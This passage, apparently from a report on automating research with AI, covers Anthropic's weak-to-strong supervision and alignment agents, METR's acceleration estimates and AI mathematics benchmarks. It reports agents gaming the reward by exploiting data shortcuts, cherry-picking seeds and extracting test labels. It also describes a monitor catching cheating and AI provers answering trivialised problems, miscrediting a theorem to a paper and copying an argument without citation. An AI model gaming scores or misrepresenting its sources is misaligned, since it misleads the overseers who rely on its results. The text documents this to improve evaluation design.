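The team also compared its agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and varies ideas based only on their scores. An idea can score badly because one setting made training unstable, and evolutionary search may then drop a whole line of research. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting and rerun the experiment. These comparisons all come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat them at full scale.

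This seems to contradict the shadow evaluations, where agents given a lot of freedom stopped exploring far too early. Having a score probably explains most of the difference. An agent working on weak-to-strong supervision could learn within hours whether an idea had helped, and had a reason to continue if the score was low. The agent designing a detector in the shadow evaluations had to decide for itself whether six failures were enough to stop.

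A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, also seems to weaken the case for varied starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which the previous section cited for its comparison with 28 safety researchers, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. They started 30 runs from one of the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the agents' methods belonged to one family, yet the scores kept rising.

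The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the August agents had all read the same literature survey, which may already have supplied the variety. The April result comes from one team of nine in each condition and may not apply to other problems.

### A method the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods in detail, including Overlap Density, which they call "alien" and which scored 0.75. It chooses which of the teacher's labels to trust by checking them against which examples the student treats as similar.

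1. The untrained student reads every training example, and the agent's program records an embedding (a list of numbers) for each. Similar examples get similar lists.
2. The program gives each example four marks. It checks whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, how many of the most similar examples have the same label, and how many similar examples there are at all. The fourth mark is highest when the teacher was moderately confident, at about 89%.
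3. It adds up the marks, keeps the better half of the examples while balancing the two labels, and discards the rest.
4. The student trains on the half that remains, using the teacher's labels.

The first two marks assume that a label is more likely to be wrong if it disagrees with the labels of very similar examples. For the fourth, the agent reasoned that extreme confidence can mean the teacher has relied on a shortcut. This is less intuitive, because most people would favour the labels the teacher was surest about.

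If the teacher makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar examples, the method will tend to keep the wrong labels because they agree with each other. This matters for human supervision because people have consistent biases too, and a method that removes only scattered mistakes would leave some of the most worrying ones in place.

Some of the other methods were much less exotic. MDL Curriculum, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the data that the teacher was most confident about, then continues on all of it at half the learning rate. The researchers had tuned four methods by hand, and none scored above 0.23. One of the four also trained on confident labels but had no second phase, which a person could easily have thought of adding. Some of these findings are therefore not very hard, in the sense that others could have reached them with little effort, and the agents'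 advantage lay largely in how many variations they could test.

### New data and a production model

Whether the findings are hard in the statistical sense depends on how the methods perform on data not used to choose them. Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had developed on the chat task and applied them to the mathematics and coding tasks. They could adjust the methods' settings but could not add or remove parts.

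The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which are much less accurate for code.

The score of 0.94 is the strongest evidence in the study, because a method that relied on quirks of the chat data would be unlikely to come so close to the ceiling on a different task. The coding results show that success also depends on the student model's existing knowledge, so these methods may fail on a new task and need to be tested there.

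The researchers had less success when they applied a method called EM Posterior to Claude Sonnet 4 on the infrastructure that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example and combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the strong model's opinion badly, because they made it choose between A and B without reasoning first. They may be right, but they have not tested this. EM Posterior had also scored only 0.78 in the original experiment. Anthropic's announcement describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the method that scored 0.97 apparently hasn't been tried at this scale.

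### How the agents cheated

The agents found ways to hack the reward, although the researchers had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to it. For instance, the researchers had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not score well by labeling programs for hard problems incorrect.

- *Shortcuts in the data.* In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it. In coding, an agent grouped the programs by which language model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
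- *Running the programs.* Agents wrote tests for the programs and read off which ones worked.
- *Lucky seeds.* Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the best model, which is the best-of-20 problem from the background section. In an extreme case, an agent used the winner to train the next generation and then selected again.
- *Recovering labels.* Agents used feedback from the scoring service to work out the correct answers to some of the test questions.

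Outside this experiment, a couple of these would be sensible, such as running a program to find out whether it works. But the task represents a future in which people can't check the answers, and a method that checks them directly doesn't show anything about how to learn from an unreliable teacher.

Limiting the number of submissions was not a practical solution because it suppressed the hacks only when agents had about ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, agents rationed their submissions and kept using the hacks. When the researchers closed one loophole, agents found another. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating, but it may have missed some.

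Wen and colleagues recommend testing each method on entirely new datasets, as they did with mathematics and coding. A second test set for the same task is not enough. Each of their tasks already had one, with questions that were harder or came from a different source, but methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still passed these sets because they contained the same patterns.

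### Several benchmarks instead of one

The August study built this remedy into the experiment. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce one kind of bad behaviour at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and tried to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved. They then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. A method that achieves 90% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't make up for making no progress on one benchmark by doing very well on the others.

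The researchers held back a further benchmark, which the agents never learned of. The agents also had to write a short paper about each method before training, and could not revise it once they had the results. This prevented them from fitting a theory to the finding afterwards, as the models in the finance experiment had done. A separate copy of Claude compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed.

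On the hidden benchmark, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behaviour. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not carry over. This supports the recommendation from April, but it also means someone has to find or build several good benchmarks for every behaviour agents work on.

A monitor that read the agents' logs found that they had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers reported none of the 39 methods as a success. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

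The evaluator rejected a method for side effects only if it clearly damaged general ability, and on the instruction-following test it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the methods did no harm and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times (0.5^10). The results are not fully independent, because every method was tested on the same 200 prompts, but the most likely explanation is that making the models safer also made them somewhat worse at following instructions.

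Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is more encouraging than the production trial in April. However, the agent had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the trial lacks the independent check that made the other results convincing.

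The study's authors later narrowed its title, which now refers to "Well-Characterized Alignment Failures".

### Questions without a score

Many of the most important questions about alignment are not well defined and have no benchmark, such as whether a model will still behave well when it is much more capable and in situations nobody has thought to test. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise measure has improved. His example is weak-to-strong generalisation. In "normal science", such as biology, they ask vaguer questions about whether an experiment was informative or an interpretation fits, but further experiments can correct their answers. In "conceptual research", they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing. His examples include philosophy, forecasts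 of the distant future, and the part of alignment research that identifies new dangers or makes the overall argument that a system is safe.

People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions, so relying on their verdicts to train or select agents is risky. Carlsmith lists three ways evaluation can fail even if the AI has no hidden aims. The AI may produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, it may cheat on their tests, or the evaluators may not know how to judge the work.

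In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine a leading plan for automating alignment research. Agents would help to make the case that the next generation of agents is safe, those agents would do more of the research, and people would eventually hand most of it over. They argue that the plan could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically misleading, and that a company could then release a dangerous system without meaning to. Mistakes of a kind that people fail to notice would be enough to cause this, even if no agent sabotaged anything.

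The argument is hard to test directly, because it concerns mistakes that evaluators would miss. There is some indirect evidence from the shadow evaluations, where an agent generalised from a few failed tests and an expert grader caught the mistake. An agent that made the same mistake in a safety assessment might look for signs of danger, find none and report that the system is safe. If the system were of an entirely new kind, there might be no expert grader to catch the mistake.

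Carlsmith is more hopeful than this suggests, for two main reasons. First, a lot of alignment research is normal science, and its experiments run quickly on a computer and give researchers access to everything inside the model. Second, agents that do this research well could use it to improve evaluation. For example, they could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also hold back recent results in a difficult field and test whether non-specialists with AI help reach the right answers.

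Experiments like these would show which evaluation methods work on questions with known answers, but people would have to assume that the same methods work on questions without known answers. That assumption may often be reasonable, but it is weakest for the kind of mistake that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because whoever planted an error in an experiment already understood it.

Carlsmith also points out that businesses need good evaluation for many other kinds of work, so a lot of money will go into improving it, but he doubts that this is enough. If bad evaluation ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, the company can try again, but if it hides a flaw in a safety assessment, there may be no second attempt. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong adds that AI companies can always fall back on objective measures of capability, such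 as revenue, while alignment research has to rely on fallible human judgment alone. If that is right, research that makes AI more capable may be easier to automate than research that makes it safe.

### Designing evaluations instead of ideas

Wen and colleagues accept that most alignment research has no such score. They think agents can already propose and test ideas, so the main difficulty now is designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. Much of a human researcher's job would then be turning vague concerns into something measurable.

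This would be real progress on any concern that people can find a good way to measure. Deception was once a vague worry too, and the August study could address it because other researchers had built benchmarks for it. But the April experiment shows how hard good measurements are to design. Specialists who expected cheating designed the three tasks, and they still had to stop agents from optimising on two of them. For a question such as whether an argument for a system's safety is sound, it is not clear what anyone would measure.

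In the longer term, Anthropic thinks weak-to-strong supervision could itself solve the problem of evaluating work that people can't reliably evaluate themselves. If agents found a method that worked across many subjects, people could train a model to evaluate such work, using their own imperfect judgments as the weak labels. Anthropic suggests trying this on Claude's ability to plan research projects.

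Nobody could calculate the PGR for such a task, because the formula needs the student's true accuracy and a ceiling from training on correct labels, and the task has no correct labels. People would have to trust a method because it had worked elsewhere, and so far the best method has scored 0.94 on one new task and 0.47 on another. A method that worked on dozens of very different tasks would deserve much more trust, and agents could do most of the testing.

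### Results that nobody understands

So far, Wen and colleagues have been able to understand what their agents discovered, and they say this took far less time than devising the methods would have. They expect the agents' methods to become harder to understand if agents aim only at a score, because a method doesn't score higher for being easy to follow. Science would then no longer be "about understanding but merely hill-climbing", they write. They call the possible result "alien science" and suggest training agents to produce work that people can read.

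In April, the methods became more complex at first, then stayed about as complex while the scores kept rising. In the August study, complexity rose over time for every kind of behaviour, but at any given stage the more complex methods did not consistently score higher.

A method that works on new data is useful for many purposes even if nobody can explain it. Alignment is a harder case because people want to apply these methods to systems whose answers they can't check. To judge whether a method will still work there, they need to know why it worked before, which is what "insight" means in this reference. Readable descriptions help, and the short papers that agents had to write in August are a step towards them. But an agent can accurately describe what its code does and still be wrong about why it helps, as The AI Scientist probably was about its two-branch diffusion model.

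### METR's measurements

In autumn 2026, the non-profit METR, which tests what AI systems can do, assessed how much AI was speeding up research across Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

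METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The public part of the evidence is mainly an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
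|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a very rough estimate of how much researchers' labour would have to speed up for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall rate would require finding improvements to algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays the same, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to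 nine times, which is more than most people would guess from hearing that progress has doubled.

Making a better model involves many decisions about what to try and has no single score, so the acceleration is some evidence that AI helps with research messier than weak-to-strong supervision. However, people at Anthropic still made many of those decisions, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The assessment therefore shows little about whether research on questions without clear answers has sped up. If it has not, the LessWrong commenter's worry becomes more pressing, because capabilities would be improving twice as fast while conceptual work on safety continued at its old pace.

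Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes some evidence on tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, the job that Wen and colleagues expect to become the bottleneck. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

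## Scales for the importance of mathematical results: Aletheia, First Proof and FrontierMath

Mathematics avoids one difficulty of alignment research, because a careful check of a proof settles whether the claim is true, but the check doesn't show whether the claim was worth proving. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before gives a new and true theorem of no interest.

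Outsiders have trouble telling such a theorem from an important one. Often only a few specialists can judge how new or significant a result is, and many people have reasons to exaggerate. AI companies want their systems to look capable, and mathematicians get more attention if they overstate what an AI contributed to their work. In 2026, Google DeepMind, First Proof and Epoch AI each introduced a different way of grading what AI systems produce.

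### Two grades for every result

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, February 2026) proposed giving every AI-assisted result two grades, one for autonomy and one for significance. The team, who work at or with Google DeepMind, took the idea from the standard levels for self-driving cars. The autonomy grade is H if people did the core mathematics, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if the AI did essentially all of the mathematics. The significance grade runs from 0 to 4. The table shows the grades the team gave their own results.

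| Significance | H: primarily human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Negligible novelty, at the level of a contest or student exercise | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1. Minor novelty, below the standard of a research paper | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2. Publishable in a reputable research journal | Two papers | Two papers, one of them generalising problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
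| 3. Major advance, at the level of the top five general journals | | | |
| 4. Landmark breakthrough of a generation | | | |

Grading autonomy and significance separately is useful because people easily confuse them. Problem 652 got the lowest grade for significance, even though its solution can accurately be described as "an AI solved an open problem with no human help", which sounds like important mathematics.

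The best autonomous result concerns eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng and two co-authors had calculated some of them but had no general formula. DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, found one without help, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the three did not know. People wrote the final paper and had also posed the question, which does not affect the autonomy grade.

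Grade 2 covers the great majority of papers that professional mathematicians write, from very minor to very influential. Feng and colleagues made it this wide to avoid arguments about the relative merit of human work, and they warn readers not to conclude from an A2 that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. This width makes the scale least precise in the range where most research falls. Grades 2 and 3 also depend on what journals would accept, so they measure publishability at least as much as insight.

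The developers graded their own system, and Feng, who led the project, wrote a paper that was graded A2. Their grades for the Erdős problems are strict, though, which makes their other grades more believable. They also say that several of the successful papers came from a wider test in which the AI made no progress on most problems.

### 700 open problems and four new answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In December 2025, the DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for errors, and a third revises it until it passes the check or the attempts run out. Mathematicians then reviewed the solutions that passed.

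| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the agent put forward | 212 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New answers, as far as the team could find | 4 |
| New answers above "negligible novelty" | 1 |

The AI's results could truthfully be reported as correct answers to 63 open problems or as one new result of minor interest. Another 137 answers were wrong even though the checker had approved them, and 12 were too ambiguous to grade.

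For five of the 13 meaningful answers, Aletheia found a solution that had already been published. For another four, it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 is almost the same as a question from a 2012 exam for selecting China's olympiad team. The remaining four answers are new, but two of them settle only part of their problem.

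Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They describe their count of new answers as an upper bound, since somebody may still find earlier solutions. They also worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying its source.

By the time the team published, it had already improved on the model used in the trial, and today's models are far stronger. The finding about the 50 answers that were correct but useless has lasted better.

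### How a hard question becomes trivial

Those 50 answers make up 79% of the technically correct ones. In each, Aletheia correctly answered a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, often one with a trivial solution. When the wording was at all ambiguous, the agent tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have seen at once that it was a misreading. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking.

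An old conjecture shows how little it takes. It was not one of the 700, because mathematicians solved it long ago. In 1936, Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that if a set A contains a positive proportion of the whole numbers, it contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, such as 5, 9, 13, 17. Written out, the claim is that for every length k there are numbers a and d such that

a, a + d, a + 2d, …, a + (k − 1)d

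all belong to A.

As written, this has a one-line proof. For any number in A, say 5, setting d = 0 gives the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, and every term belongs to A. The proof is valid but worthless, because everyone who has worked on the problem assumes that d is greater than zero. With that condition added, the claim is a famous theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975, almost forty years after it was conjectured.

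Lean would accept the one-line proof if the person who typed in the statement had left out "d > 0". Noticing the omission requires knowing what Erdős wanted to find out, which can be hard because his wording was sometimes ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each ambiguous problem for his site. Aletheia still misread 50 of them.

### First Proof: refereeing answers like journal papers

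First Proof avoids much of this ambiguity by taking problems from mathematicians who have already solved them and can say exactly what they meant. In its first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the problems and nobody formally graded the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which was a proper test with much stricter rules.

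- Each of the ten problems came up in its contributor's own research and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages.
- Contributors wrote a statement beforehand about how new their argument was and how long it had taken them.
- The organisers first tried the problems on several public models. They dropped one because the answer followed at once from a published result, and another at its author's request after an AI search found a similar shortcut.
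- Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten with no human help. The organisers ran the systems themselves.
- Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. Thirty took part in all.

The referees used four grades. "Essentially flawless" means that any complaints are about style. An answer needs "minor revisions" if an expert could fix its errors so reliably that nobody would have to check the fix. It needs "major revisions" if the strategy may work but requires substantial repair. The referees rejected answers with no clear way forward.

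Three of the four systems were university scaffolds: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt.

| | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
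| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil gave no answer to one problem because of a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus. Between them, the systems got one of the top two grades on seven of the ten problems.

The grades are worded like a journal's decisions but mostly measure correctness. The organisers told referees not to grade a correct, comprehensible answer below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. On Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, ProofCouncil adapted a paper by Richard Schwartz without citing it, following parts of it line by line and even keeping its labels. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission for this, but under the rules ProofCouncil got "minor revisions".

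The contributors' statements help readers judge how hard such a finding is. Schwartz wrote in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve Problem 2 fairly quickly, while someone without it might need years. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. All three systems that solved the problem followed his published argument. Their solutions were correct, but others who had read that paper could have found them without great effort.

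The same statements show that human effort is a poor guide to what these systems find difficult.

| Problem | Effort reported by the contributors | Answers with a top-two grade |
|---|---|---|
| 6, on lattices | Four to five months, including work on a related conjecture | 2 of 3 |
| 5, on a random heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 4, on stretching four-dimensional boxes | Two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
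| 7, on a new topological object | A few hours | 4 of 4 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's flawless answer to Problem 6 cost $11. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 was the most impressive in the round because it used a new approach and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had.

On Problem 4, two of the failed answers replaced the question with an easier one, as Aletheia had done. The Moonshot Harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It presented that theorem as a quotation from an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem.

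### The part of research that First Proof leaves out

Abouzaid and colleagues again stress the importance of finding the right question. They say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure this ability in an AI system, so they test only proofs.

Problem 7 shows how much this leaves out. Its three contributors had defined a new kind of geometric object, built from all the ways of joining up the letters of a word, and asked whether such an object can always be shrunk to a point. According to Sucharit Sarkar, one of the contributors, the definition is the novel part, and the object's properties are fairly easy to work out once someone understands it. All four systems solved the problem by finding a counterexample, but none had to invent the object or see why it might be worth studying.

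Systems have since become much better at what First Proof tests. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, held in October, ProofCouncil, now running mainly on newer models, answered nine of ten problems correctly for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers now penalise wrong answers, so a system scores better by reporting that it has no proof than by giving a wrong one. They also score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. The third round still had no score for importance, and it could hardly include a major open problem, because every problem already had a proof of at most 12 pages.

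### FrontierMath: ranking the problem before anyone solves it

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a benchmark of problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI chose them. A pilot version appeared in January 2026, and the benchmark had 50 problems by the end of July. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed how much solving each one would matter. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers by who would care about a solution.

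- *Moderately interesting.* Somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It is connected to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme.
- *Solid result.* A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were at this level, though few people outside the subfield would notice.
- *Major advance.* The typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
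- *Breakthrough.* The typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it, and it could be among the best results of the year.

The minimum of ten years and two teams excludes problems that are open only because nobody has tried them. Such problems accounted for much of Aletheia's success. The standard is not demanding, since two teams could each have spent an afternoon on a problem, but the board's judgment applies as well.

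To qualify, a problem must also have an answer that a computer program can check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus signs with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Finding one is very hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Nobody has to read a proof, so Epoch AI can test many systems.

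This requirement favours questions that ask for a particular object, mainly in combinatorics and number theory. A program can recognise a counterexample but usually cannot confirm that none exists. In the commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, could qualify for this kind of benchmark but a proof could not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November 2026. The benchmark therefore cannot include proofs like this one, which is among the most important results AI has contributed to.

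The programs can also accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. Litt expects that some may test for something weaker than the real problem or have a loophole that a model could exploit. That would be another form of the d = 0 trick, with the mistake in the checking program. Epoch AI has removed two problems because their programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

### What AI has solved, and who gets the credit

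The first solution, in March 2026, settled a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Brian had rated the conjecture moderately interesting, and according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he planned to write up the solution for publication.

In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. A conjecture from 2019 would not have met the ten-year minimum anyway. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem that an AI had also solved, after deciding that no solution to it would be publishable on its own.

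Both decisions may well have been right. But problems tend to look less impressive once somebody has solved them, and removing solved problems lowers AI's measured success rate. If AI solves five problems out of 50 and Epoch AI then drops two of the five, the rate falls from 10% to about 6%. To guard against this, the board could rerate some unsolved problems along with the solved ones, without knowing which ones AI had solved.

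In August, two better-known problems were solved. Alpöge, two other people and Claude found the Hadamard matrix of order 668, along with matrices for every other missing order up to 2,000. Alpöge announced them in a post that consisted of little more than the matrix. Some mathematicians were annoyed by this "one-tweet mathematics", but Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, was delighted. The post is enough to establish that the matrix exists, but it doesn't explain why it exists or how to find the next one.

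The other was the problem of whether some polynomial with rational coefficients has roots whose symmetries are exactly those in the finite group M23. A team working with AI solved it, but one member said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) at first credited this solution to humans, because it credited AI only when the core ideas were unambiguously the AI's. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. This label is close to the C in DeepMind's scale.

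For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom also picked 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open that he thought were both significant and difficult. Systems have to prove or disprove a statement written in Lean, so they cannot choose a convenient interpretation of the problem, though a mistake in the Lean statement could still allow one. With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. These five solutions matter far more than Aletheia's 13 because an expert had picked the problems for their importance before any model solved them.

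### The four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

The list of open problems also included one that amounted to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. In December 2026, two months after OpenAI's mass release of AI-written mathematics, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

The conjecture is about two ways in which spaces can be the same. Two spaces are continuously the same if stretching and bending can turn one into the other without tearing or gluing. They are smoothly the same if they can also be matched up without corners or creases in either direction. In 1982, Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere is continuously the same as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The smooth conjecture was that every smooth space of this kind is also smoothly the same as that sphere. A space that matches the sphere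 continuously but not smoothly is called an exotic sphere, and a single one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

OpenAI published six papers, which total about 465 pages according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). They give two proofs. One counts "monopoles", which are solutions to equations from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. A Lean proof covers the monopole argument, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the checker accepted its central theorem. The Lean proof establishes that an exotic sphere exists, but it does not cover the papers' further results, including that there are infinitely many.

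Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, calls the conjecture "the last great problem of geometric topology". Morrison is especially excited about the lasagna proof, but jokes that it may be nonsense until somebody checks it in Lean, and has started a public project to do so. Verifying this second proof would be worthwhile even though it would not make it any more certain that the conjecture is false. It would show that the lasagna tools can detect exotic spheres, and other people could then use them on other spaces.

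In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had not yet solved anything in Epoch AI's top two tiers. By those definitions, the Poincaré result is clearly a breakthrough. On DeepMind's scale it surely deserves at least a 3, but that grade refers to publication in a top journal, and peer review in mathematics usually takes more than a year.

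### Grading the problem or grading the solution

| | DeepMind's scale | First Proof | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns a high grade | Novelty and publishability, with autonomy graded separately | A correct proof, with writing and citation scored separately since October | Solving a problem that many mathematicians care about |
| Who decides | So far, the system's developers and experts they consult | Outside referees who don't know which system wrote the answer | An editorial board for importance, a program for correctness |
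| When | After the solution | After the solution, with difficulty described beforehand | Before the solution, though Epoch AI has dropped problems afterwards |

Deciding importance in advance is useful when companies announce their own results. Because Epoch AI had already put the Poincaré problem on its list, OpenAI could not inflate the problem's importance after solving it, and sceptics cannot now say that it never mattered. A fixed list also shows how many problems AI has failed to solve, which a company's selection of successes does not.

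But a problem's grade doesn't measure how important its solution is. Bloom says this depends on whether the methods are new, whether they help with other problems, and whether they change how people understand an area. His example is an AI-generated counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Its ideas already existed, but they brought deep results from number theory into combinatorics, where other people can now use them. A proof that relied on a one-off trick would have earned the same tier. Bloom adds that the importance of a solution can take years or decades to become clear.

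Grading in advance also works only for questions that somebody has already asked. If an agent came up with a fruitful definition, like the one behind Problem 7, or a conjecture that opened a new field, Epoch AI would have no tier for it and First Proof would have no human solution to compare it with. Experts could grade it on DeepMind's scale, but only after they had worked out what it was good for.

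## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. An unreleased model had produced all of the results. FrontierMath's editors assessed each of their 50 open problems before listing it, but OpenAI left readers to work out how much each result mattered.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

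OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the shares that OpenAI describes as full and partial solutions, and the approximate numbers below are calculated from those shares.

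| | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Posed to the model | 4,000 | 100% |
| Fully solved | 235 | 5.9% |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | 3,628 | 90.7% |

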